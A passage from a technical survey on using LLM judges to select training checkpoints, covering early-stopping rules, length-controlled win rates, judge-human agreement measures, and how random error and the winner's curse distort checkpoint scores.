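In 2024, Yuan and colleagues used an LLM judge for early stopping. In their method, a model scores its own answers and learns from the resulting preferences, over several rounds. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps during preference training, and Claude 2 compared each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. They describe swapping the order of the answers in their final tests with GPT-4, but not in these comparisons.

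Using different judges for stopping and testing was a strength of this design because the final results didn't depend only on the preferences of the model that chose the checkpoints. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% after the first round to 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. But without a comparison with the last checkpoint or another stopping rule, we can't tell how much the judge contributed to these results.

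*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, developed the procedure further. The researchers wanted models to obey limits such as "300 words or less". They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and at the end of each epoch, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare its answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous checkpoint's answers. They then added length limits to the prompts and had GPT-4-Turbo compare each of the checkpoint's new answers with an answer within the limit from one of three strong models. They averaged the two win rates and stopped training if the average fell.

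This rule averages two different measurements. A win rate against a fixed opponent rises as the model improves, but a win rate against the previous checkpoint depends on how much the model has improved since then, so it can fall while the model is still improving. Suppose a checkpoint beats its predecessor on 65% of the ordinary prompts and beats the fixed opponent in 10% of the comparisons with length limits. The next checkpoint beats that one on 58% of the ordinary prompts and wins 14% of the comparisons with length limits. It is better on both sets, but the average has dropped from 37.5% to 36%, so the run stops.

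To avoid this, a developer could stop only when the win rate against the previous checkpoint falls below 50%. Training would then continue even if the model improved more slowly, although the chain of comparisons could still drift. Measuring both sets against fixed opponents would avoid the problem.

### Length control

Longer answers often win comparisons, and training tends to make answers longer, so a judge may favour later checkpoints for their length alone. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by estimating what the win rate would have been if both sides' answers had been the same length.

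They fit a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction).

The first term is the general difference between the model and its opponent. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is, but very large differences count for little more than large ones. The third term accounts for some instructions suiting one side better. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each prompt and average the results.

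For example, suppose the length term for a prompt is 0.6 and the other two add up to 0.2. The predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.8), or 69%. Without the length term it is logistic(0.2), or 55%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking models to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the brief instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. With the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

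Length can still affect the win rate after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found that one model's length-controlled win rate could range from 23 to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The correction may also remove part of a real improvement if later checkpoints write longer answers because they add necessary detail.

### Instruct-SkillMix

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, used the length-controlled win rate to choose among the checkpoints of a finished run. They had GPT-4-Turbo write training examples that combined different skills, and fine-tuned small models on them for 15 epochs. After each epoch, each model answered 100 held-out instructions, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 grader compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. The researchers kept the checkpoint that scored highest. This took 1,500 comparisons per run, just under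 twice as many as a single AlpacaEval test uses.

For one run, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4,000 examples, they published the results for every epoch. Some are shown below, with win rates in per cent.

| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate on 100 held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
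| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1 | 30.1 |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 14 | 2.24 | 38.5 | 30.4 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

The judge chose epoch 11, which scored 29.77% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Epoch 2 had the lowest validation loss but scored only 16.5%. Validation loss did much worse here than in the mathematics and commonsense runs of Chang and colleagues, where choosing checkpoints by it lowered the score by less than a point on average.

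But the last checkpoint scored 30.8% on AlpacaEval, a point more than the judge's choice. From epoch 7 onwards, the AlpacaEval scores stayed between 28.1 and 30.8%, while those on the held-out prompts varied between 38.5 and 52.8%. The judge's scores were useful for showing that the model had improved greatly since epoch 2. Epoch 11's lead over the other late checkpoints was probably mostly random error, which is large with 100 prompts.

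Early stopping on the same scores could have picked a much worse checkpoint. The held-out win rate dipped from 20.7% at epoch 1 to 20.4% at epoch 2, so a patience of one would have ended the run there and selected epoch 1, which scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval. A patience of two would have been enough to reach epoch 11.

AlpacaEval is also a weak check on this judge, because the same grader picked the checkpoint and scored the benchmark. Both times it compared the model with GPT-4-Turbo, which had also written the training data. The benchmark therefore tests whether the grader's preferences carried over to new prompts. It doesn't show whether people would have preferred epoch 11 to epoch 2, although the gap is large enough that they may well have.

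### What recent reports disclose

Large training projects don't always use a judge to choose checkpoints, even when they use one elsewhere. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge answers for some of their preference data, after GPT-5 did worse in early experiments. But they picked their fine-tuning checkpoints with benchmarks and informal questions. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models for operations research, combines validation loss with tests of general ability. It also checks whether fine-tuning works better from the new checkpoint than from the original model.

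Xu, Li and Salas describe selection by a judge in much more detail, but *PragReST* is unusually explicit for a smaller project. It saves a checkpoint at every training step, scores each on 100 new questions per category and keeps the one with the most answers scoring above a fixed threshold. The same judge supplied the rewards during training, so the selection can't show whether the model has improved or merely learned to get high scores from that judge.

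An AI agent can also make the decision. In *AutoMaster* (2026), an agent runs a series of fine-tuning experiments, receives benchmark scores and records of how each model tackled the tasks, and chooses a checkpoint at the end. It chooses by interpreting the accumulated results rather than by applying a formula fixed beforehand, and it reports its choice in a final report.

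## Agreement with people, and what kind of agreement the choice needs

Developers usually justify an LLM judge by reporting how well it agrees with people, but agreement can mean several things. Answer-level agreement is how often the judge and people give the same verdict on individual answers or pairs of answers. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of whole models matches the human ranking. Within-run agreement is how closely the judge's ordering of checkpoints from one training run matches the human ordering.

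To choose a checkpoint, a judge needs to agree with people on how the checkpoints within a run rank. Most published figures measure agreement on answers or whole models, and a judge can do well on both and still put a run's checkpoints in the wrong order.

### Even errors and one-sided errors

Suppose three checkpoints each answer 1,000 prompts, and people would call each answer good or bad. The table shows the percentage of each checkpoint's answers that people and two hypothetical judges call good.

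| Checkpoint | People | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54.0 | 60 |
| 2 | 64 | 55.6 | 70 |
| 3 | 68 | 57.2 | 68 |

Judge C misjudges 30% of answers, regardless of which checkpoint wrote them or whether they are good or bad. For checkpoint 3, it passes 476 of the 680 good answers and 96 of the 320 bad ones, or 572 in total. It still ranks the checkpoints correctly, but its errors shrink the gaps between them from 4 percentage points to 1.6, so chance could more easily reverse the order.

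Judge D makes no mistakes on checkpoints 1 and 3. On checkpoint 2, it passes 60 of the 360 bad answers. That is 60 errors in 3,000 answers, so judge D agrees with people 98% of the time, compared with 70% for judge C. But judge D picks checkpoint 2, with a regret of 4 points.

The reason judge C works is easy to write down. If a judge passes a share s of good answers and a share f of bad ones, a checkpoint with a true share Q of good answers gets the score

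J = f + (s − f)Q.

If s is larger than f and both are the same for every checkpoint, a better checkpoint gets a higher score. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) found that a judge that behaves the same way for every checkpoint is enough to recover the ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more.

For example, suppose answers deserve a 1, 2 or 3. Checkpoint X produces only answers that deserve a 2. Checkpoint Y produces 45% that deserve a 3 and 55% that deserve a 1, so its true average is 1.9. A judge that scores the 1s and 3s correctly but gives half of the 2s a 1 will give X an average of 1.5 and Y an average of 1.9. The judge ranks the worse checkpoint first even though it scores the same kind of answer the same way from both checkpoints.

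Good agreement on whole models doesn't guarantee good agreement within a run either. Suppose each candidate's judge score is its true win rate plus an independent error. The correlation between score and quality is then

r = σ_Q / √(σ_Q² + σ_e²),

where σ_Q is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and σ_e is that of the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and the candidates are models whose win rates have one of 15, the correlation is 0.98. If the candidates are checkpoints whose win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 0.32. The judge is equally accurate in both cases.

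Conversely, a judge that marks down one company's style may rank different models badly but order the checkpoints of a single run correctly, because those checkpoints all share a style.

### Agreement on single answers

The best-known evidence for LLM judges measures agreement on single comparisons. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics and had experts compare different chatbots' answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

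Both figures are lower when ties are counted. *MindTailor* (2026), which uses LLM judges to compare emotional-support chatbots, cites a finding that people agreed with each other 63% of the time on MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with people 60% of the time when it scored answers one at a time. The judge's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference between the chatbots it was comparing grew.

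In June 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, published a much larger test. They ran 21 judges from nine companies on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. Besides raw agreement, they reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

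Correcting for chance can make a large difference. If the judge and people each prefer answer A half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. If both prefer A 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The same observed 80% then gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than random guessing in those proportions. Such skewed preferences could easily arise when a developer compares a late checkpoint with a very early one that nearly always loses.

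Here are the results for six of the judges. Raw agreement is in per cent and leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8 | 0.430 | 0.715 |
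| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8 | 0.376 | 0.372 |

For all 21 judges, raw agreement on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa (counting a kappa of 0.50 as 50 points). Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie).

Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. With p_e at one third, a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, but the paper reports a kappa of about 0.48 for such a judge. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which raw agreement leaves out and kappa seems to include. An agreement of 65% over all comparisons would give a kappa of 0.48, and 65% is close to the 2023 figures with ties. If so, including ties lowers the figure by about 20 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17.

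Ties matter a lot when comparing checkpoints because neighbouring checkpoints will often write equally good answers, and raw agreement leaves these cases out. A judge that picks a winner where people see a tie does little harm if it favours each checkpoint equally often, but a consistent preference for longer answers could decide the ranking.

A judge's rank also depended on the task. JudgeBench has 350 items, labelled for objective correctness instead of preference. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. The highest and lowest kappas were only 0.135 apart on MT-Bench, compared with 0.604 on JudgeBench. A developer who picks a judge by its MT-Bench result alone therefore relies on small differences that may not hold for their own task.

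A judge's consistency isn't evidence that it agrees with people. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias. Answers in one position won about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions. The researchers had turned off or restricted the reasoning that some of these models can do before giving a verdict, so those models might do better without those limits.

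### Agreement on whole models

Researchers often compare two rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and reversed rankings have a τ of −1. A random ranking orders half the pairs correctly on average, so its average τ is 0.

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) used this measure to test 48 judges: eight reward models, and ten language models each prompted in four ways. The judges scored 63 models' answers to 500 difficult instructions. The researchers then compared each judge's ranking of the models with the ranking from human votes on a similar set of English prompts in Chatbot Arena.

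The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", reached a τ of 0.83, which means it ordered about 11 in 12 pairs of models the way people did. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The prompting method mattered nearly as much as the choice of judge model. Asking for a score generally produced better rankings than asking for a comparison with a fixed opponent, although GPT-4o was an exception. The judges that did best on RewardBench, which tests verdicts on single pairs of answers, were not always the best at ranking models.

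The paper also found that some judges exaggerated the differences between models. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Exaggeration makes the win rates less accurate but doesn't change the order of the models, and the judges that exaggerated more tended to rank models better (a correlation of 0.55).

Bias for or against particular models was more harmful. For each model, Gera and colleagues averaged the difference between its win rate according to the judge and its win rate according to people, after correcting for exaggeration. The more this average varied from model to model, the worse the judge's ranking tended to be (a correlation of −0.56). Many judges shared the same biases. They often ranked Athene-70B first, although people did not. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank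 among the judges was 38. These are real cases of judge D's problem, in which errors are concentrated on one candidate.

Some real judges also resemble judge C. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges had a median kappa of only 0.217 with human votes. Their median τ with the human ranking of nine systems was 0.667, which means that 30 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the same order as in the human ranking, although the ranking changed with the judge.

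The closest match with human rankings comes from a reward model trained on a very large number of human votes. Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, announced AutoEval in July 2026 as a way to score new models before enough people have voted on them. AutoEval has the new model answer real prompts that another model has already answered, then scores both answers. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two scores into a fraction of a vote for the new model, so a narrow lead counts for little more than half a vote. Arena computes its usual rating from these fractions together with the human votes for other models.

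To test AutoEval, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released afterwards. The rank correlation between AutoEval's rankings and the live results was above 0.98. In pairwise comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one more than 90% of the time when the true gap was above 10 points, and every time when it was above 15. Models within 5 points of each other were too close to separate even with human votes.

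Those gaps are smaller than they may seem. Arena's ratings follow an Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a model with a 10-point lead should win about 51.4% of comparisons. If each checkpoint in a run would be expected to win 49% of comparisons with the one before, neighbouring checkpoints are about 7 points apart. AutoEval might well rank such a pair in the wrong order, despite its near-perfect rank correlation.

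Most developers would have a less accurate judge than the reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes. Arena reports that this model predicts human preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints are the hard case

A rank correlation over many models mostly reflects easy pairs, such as a leading model and a small one from two years earlier. The checkpoints in a training run may include very few such pairs.

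*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the easy pairs contribute to agreement with people. It compares several automatic benchmarks with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, using all pairs of models and then only pairs whose benchmark scores were close. The table shows τ for two benchmarks that use LLM judges.

| Pairs of models included | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
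|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Less than 10 points apart | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Less than 5 points apart | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Less than 2 points apart | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Less than 1 point apart | 0.28 | 0.00 |

A τ of 0.20 means that the benchmark and people agree on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Yet research papers typically report improvements of about 2 points on AlpacaEval, and the late checkpoints of Kaur and colleagues were nearly that close together.

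*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports the same decline on a different scale. With GPT-4o judging answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, agreement with the human ranking was 25 points lower for pairs of models about 40 Arena points apart. With that gap, the better model should still win about 56% of comparisons.

The judge may have ordered some of the reversed pairs correctly, because the human ranking is uncertain for models of similar quality.

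Checkpoints may also be easier to order than unrelated models in one respect. They come from the same starting model and data, so they usually have a similar style. A judge that overrates this style will overrate all of them by about the same amount, which doesn't change their order. The advantage disappears if training steadily changes the style, for instance by making answers longer or adding more headings.

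A developer therefore can't use agreement figures for unrelated models to predict how well a judge will order the checkpoints of one run. That requires people and judges to rate the successive outputs of a single process.

### Eleven rounds of advice for rice farmers

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of this kind in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*. Their 11 versions are successive rounds of rewriting by one language model with fixed weights, not training checkpoints. But the judges' task was similar, since they had to find the best point in a series that improves and then gets worse.

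The researchers had data on the soil, weather, management and yields of 28 rice fields in Fukushima, Japan. They trained a statistical model to predict yield and charted the factors that most influenced its predictions. In round 0, Claude Sonnet 4 turned the chart into advice for farmers. In each of the next ten rounds, it proposed further analyses, wrote the code for them, and rewrote the advice using the results.

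The first few rewrites made the advice more specific. In round 0, the model recommended shallow flooding without giving a depth. In round 3, it gave water depths in centimetres and the temperatures at which farmers should act. In later rounds it added simulations, risk measures and long-term profitability, and by round 10 it had produced 93 figures.

Twelve crop scientists with doctorates and 14 LLM judges from five companies scored every version from 1 to 7 on seven criteria: specificity, clarity, conciseness, practicality, relevance to the local context, attention to costs, and scientific credibility. Each rater saw the versions in random order without their round numbers.

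The scientists' average score rose from 3.68 for round 0 to 4.91 for round 3, then fell to 2.64 by round 10. The judges' average rose from 4.78 to a peak of 6.21 at round 4 and ended at 5.18. Keeping the last version would have meant a score about 2.3 points below the peak on the scientists' scale and given farmers worse advice than the first draft. The judges also scored the last version well below their peak, but still above the first draft.

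The judges' scores were much too high, exceeding the scientists' by 1.4 to 2.3 points on every criterion. A constant excess across rounds doesn't affect the choice, and the judges kept much of the scientists' order. The rank correlation over the 11 rounds ranged from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for scientific credibility. It was 0.76 for the overall average, but with only 11 rounds the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.94.

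Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how well the judges located the best version by comparing where the judges' and scientists' scores peaked in eight series, one for each criterion and one for the overall average. In all eight, the average of the 14 judges' scores peaked within one round of the scientists' scores.

Individual judges differed widely in how often they came within one round of the scientists' peak. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so on seven of the eight series (87.5%), while Claude Sonnet 4, which had also written the advice, did so on only one (12.5%). A random pick from the 11 rounds would land within one round of a peak at round 3 about 27% of the time. One of the eight series is the average of the other seven, so they aren't independent tests, and the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the difference between judges.

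Judges and people can agree for a bad reason, as they did on attention to costs. The scientists' scores on this criterion kept rising until round 7 or 8, and the judges' until round 9. But the data contained no prices or costs, so the model had been adding unsupported economic advice. The scientists rewarded this too, at least on this criterion.

Results for real checkpoints might be worse, because the small changes between neighbouring checkpoints late in a run are harder to follow than scores that move by more than 2 points on a 7-point scale. They might also be better, because a checkpoint's score is an average over many answers, so one oddly phrased answer has less influence than in these results, where each round consisted of a single text.

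### Good overall agreement, weak signal between candidates

To check a judge, a developer might have people rate answers from several checkpoints, then correlate all the ratings with the judge's scores. The correlation can be high even if the judge is useless for choosing between the checkpoints. In this invented example, people and a judge score two checkpoints' answers from 1 to 10.

| Prompt | Checkpoint 1, people | Checkpoint 1, judge | Checkpoint 2, people | Checkpoint 2, judge |
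|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Hard | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The correlation over the six answers is 0.92. But people prefer checkpoint 1 on every prompt, and the judge always gives checkpoint 2 the higher score. The correlation is high only because both checkpoints do well on the easy prompt and badly on the hard one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem in real data. He studied best-of-N selection, where a judge picks one of several model-written answers to a prompt, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each from similar Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset's reference scores were the standard of quality.

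Over all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. To isolate the part that matters for selection, Landesberg split each score into the prompt's average and the answer's distance from it:

S(x, i) = μ(x) + ε(x, i),

where x is the prompt and i the answer. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After removing the prompt averages, the correlation fell to 0.27.

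The study then measured how much the judge's choices improved quality:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice).

The judge's recovery was 21%, meaning that its choices achieved 21% of the possible gain in average reference score over random choice. For example, if random choices averaged 0.60 and the best choices averaged 0.70, the judge's choices would average about 0.62. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

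Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge could give any score up to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt got equal scores. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, having GPT-5 compare the two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring when the tokens each method used were taken into account.

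Stronger judges had a stronger signal. On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2. The overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts for all five judges tested.

A weak judge may add almost nothing to a simple vote. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model chose among candidate answers to 500 school mathematics questions. Its choices were right 56.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for taking the most common answer. On 30 questions that required combining facts from several documents, it did 10 percentage points worse than the vote, a difference of three questions.

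Choosing a checkpoint is easier than choosing an answer to one prompt, because the developer can average over many prompts. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be a suitable measure for ranking whole models. Checkpoints that all answer the same n prompts are a special case, though, because the prompt averages cancel out when we subtract one checkpoint's mean score from another's:

J(a) − J(b) = (1/n) Σ [ε(x, a) − ε(x, b)].

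Ordering the checkpoints depends only on the differences between their answers to the same prompt, so the judge's ability to recognise hard prompts doesn't help. Averaging over prompts makes even a weak signal usable if the judge's errors affect both checkpoints equally.

The signal may still be very small. In Landesberg's data, when the reference scores of two answers to the same prompt differed by 0.10, their judge scores differed by only about 0.018 on average (both scales run from 0 to 1). If the same ratio held for two checkpoints whose true averages were 0.05 apart, the expected gap in judge scores would be about 0.009. That gap would favour the better checkpoint, but a slight bias towards the worse one could reverse it.

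Including bad candidates in the check can hide all of this. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers. The same would happen if a developer checked a judge on a set that included the untrained starting model. The figures would improve because the judge could recognize the obvious gain from training, but they would show little about how well it could choose between the last few checkpoints.

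## Random error and the inflated score of the winner

If a developer repeats an evaluation with new prompts, the scores change a little, even though the checkpoints and the judge are the same. This random error favours no particular checkpoint and averages out as the number of prompts grows, unlike a systematic error such as a judge's bias towards long answers.

Random error can make a developer pick the wrong checkpoint. It also makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is, even when the choice is right.

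### Where random error comes from

One source of random error is the choice of prompts. The developer tests a few hundred of the prompts that users might send, and a different few hundred might suit a checkpoint better or worse. Another is the sampling of answers, because at any temperature above 0 a checkpoint can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. The judge is a third source, since it may change its verdict when given the same answers again.

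Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's result on a random prompt into two parts:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt.

With an LLM judge, the random error within a prompt includes both the sampling of answers and the judge's inconsistency. A developer can isolate the inconsistency by having the judge evaluate the same answers repeatedly. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) did this for creative writing, with five independent ratings and five independent comparisons per item.

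### The standard error of a win rate

Leave ties aside and count each win as 1 and each loss as 0. If a checkpoint's true win rate is p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), and the standard error of the average over n independent prompts is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Near a win rate of 50%, the standard error is about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of prompts. That is 5.0 percentage points for 100 prompts, 3.1 for 253 and 1.6 for 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured win rate of 55% on 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate from 45% to 65%.

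Ties reduce the variance of the win rate because each counts as half a win, which is closer to the average than a win or a loss. Yuan and colleagues' win rate of 71.9% on 256 prompts, about a third of them ties, has a standard error of 2.2 points. The same win rate without ties would have a standard error of 2.8 points.

Errors of this size can cause large differences between checkpoints' scores. If nine equally good checkpoints had independent errors of 5 points, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about 15 points on average. The scores of the last nine checkpoints in Kaur and colleagues' run spanned 14.3 points. The errors in those scores were probably smaller than 5 points and partly shared, however, so some of the spread may reflect real differences in quality.

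Judging more prompts reduces random error more than judging the same prompts repeatedly. Yagubyan found that 13.6% of repeated verdicts disagreed with the majority verdict. Inconsistency of that size accounts for at most 0.12 of a total variance of 0.25 per prompt. Judging each of 100 prompts four times would therefore lower the standard error from 5.0 to about 4.0 points at best, while judging 400 prompts once each would lower it to 2.5.

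### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

To choose a checkpoint, the developer needs the differences between scores more than the scores themselves. If two checkpoints answer separate sets of 100 prompts, their errors are independent and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 5, or 7.1 points. If they answer the same prompts, the error they share cancels out of the difference. With a standard error σ for each score and a correlation ρ between the two checkpoints' results on the same prompt,

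SE(difference) = σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints' scores is 5.0 points if the correlation is 0.5 and 3.2 points if it is 0.8. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the variance of the difference was about equal to the variance of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Checkpoints from one run may be more alike, although sampling would make even identical checkpoints differ on some prompts.

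The error can also be calculated from the prompts on which the verdicts differ. If one checkpoint wins and the other loses on a share d of the prompts, and their win rates differ by Δ, then

SE(difference) = √((d − Δ²) / n).

When d is 20% and the win rates differ only slightly, the standard error is 4.5 points for 100 prompts and 1.4 points for 1,000.

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces random error further. Wang gives an example with models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Comparing two models as if they had answered separate sets of problems requires a difference of 11 points for significance at the 5% level. A paired comparison reduces the required difference to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

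Neighbouring checkpoints can supply the repeated answers. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. In a paired comparison with one answer per task, one run led by 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging this way can help us decide whether training is still helping, but it can't show which of the five checkpoints is best.

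A smooth training curve can give false confidence because every checkpoint on it answers the same prompts, so its ups and downs don't show how the scores would change on other prompts. Generating at temperature 0 doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of prompts. In an example from Wang, two models that never vary their answers get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but each score has a standard error of 5 points as an estimate for other questions.

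### The winner's curse

Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints, all with a true win rate of 50%, and the judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be too high on average, because choosing it means choosing the checkpoint with the most favorable error. It would be 50% or less only if all ten errors were zero or negative, which happens about once in a thousand times.

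The expected size of the luckiest error is

inflation = κσ,

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are checkpoints. For ten checkpoints κ is 1.54, so the winner's expected score is 57.7%, or 7.7 points too high. The table gives the inflation in points for other cases, still assuming equally good checkpoints with independent errors.

| Prompts | 4 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 30 checkpoints |
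|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| 253 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Using the same prompts for all checkpoints reduces the inflation, since a shared error can't help one checkpoint beat another. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls from 7.7 points to 5.4.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this situation with equally good candidates answering the same 500 questions. The winner's score was too high by 1.5 points with 3 candidates, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50. The best of 50 candidates outscored the best of 3 in 94% of trials. Comparing two training runs by their best checkpoints therefore favors the run that saved more checkpoints.

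### An inflated score can go with a good choice

In the example of ten equal checkpoints, the reported score is 7.7 points too high but the selection regret is zero, because any choice is as good as any other. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers candidates of different quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of s among the candidates and each candidate's own error has one of e, the formula can be written as

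expected overstatement = κe² / √(s² + e²).

Error shared by all candidates adds another term, which averages zero on fresh prompts. Under the same assumptions, the expected regret is κs(1 − s/√(s² + e²)). Here are the results, in points, for ten checkpoints and an error of 5 points.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Expected overstatement | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
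| 5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The winner's score is most inflated when the checkpoints are nearly equal, as is common late in a run, but regret is then low. Regret is highest when the differences between checkpoints are large enough to matter but small enough for random error to hide.

Chang and colleagues measured this inflation in real fine-tuning runs and call it same-item optimism. For each of their 75 original runs, they split the test questions into halves, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with 200 random splits. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used for picking but by only 0.05 on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34), so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

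Checkpoint agreement, which doesn't use the correct answers, had a smaller gap. Its lead was 0.28 points on the half used for picking and −0.03 on the other half. The winner's score can therefore be inflated even without an answer key, and the same reasoning applies to scores from an LLM judge.

### Keeping whatever scores better

Early stopping compares new checkpoints with the best one so far. Hu and Tang studied a similar process, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. In each round, the model received its current instructions and four mistakes, and wrote four new versions. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, the best-scoring version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection questions.

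The tasks were classifying questions into 50 types (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A program marked the answers, so the results aren't affected by an LLM judge's biases. Another 600 questions per task, not used for selection, gave an estimate of true accuracy.

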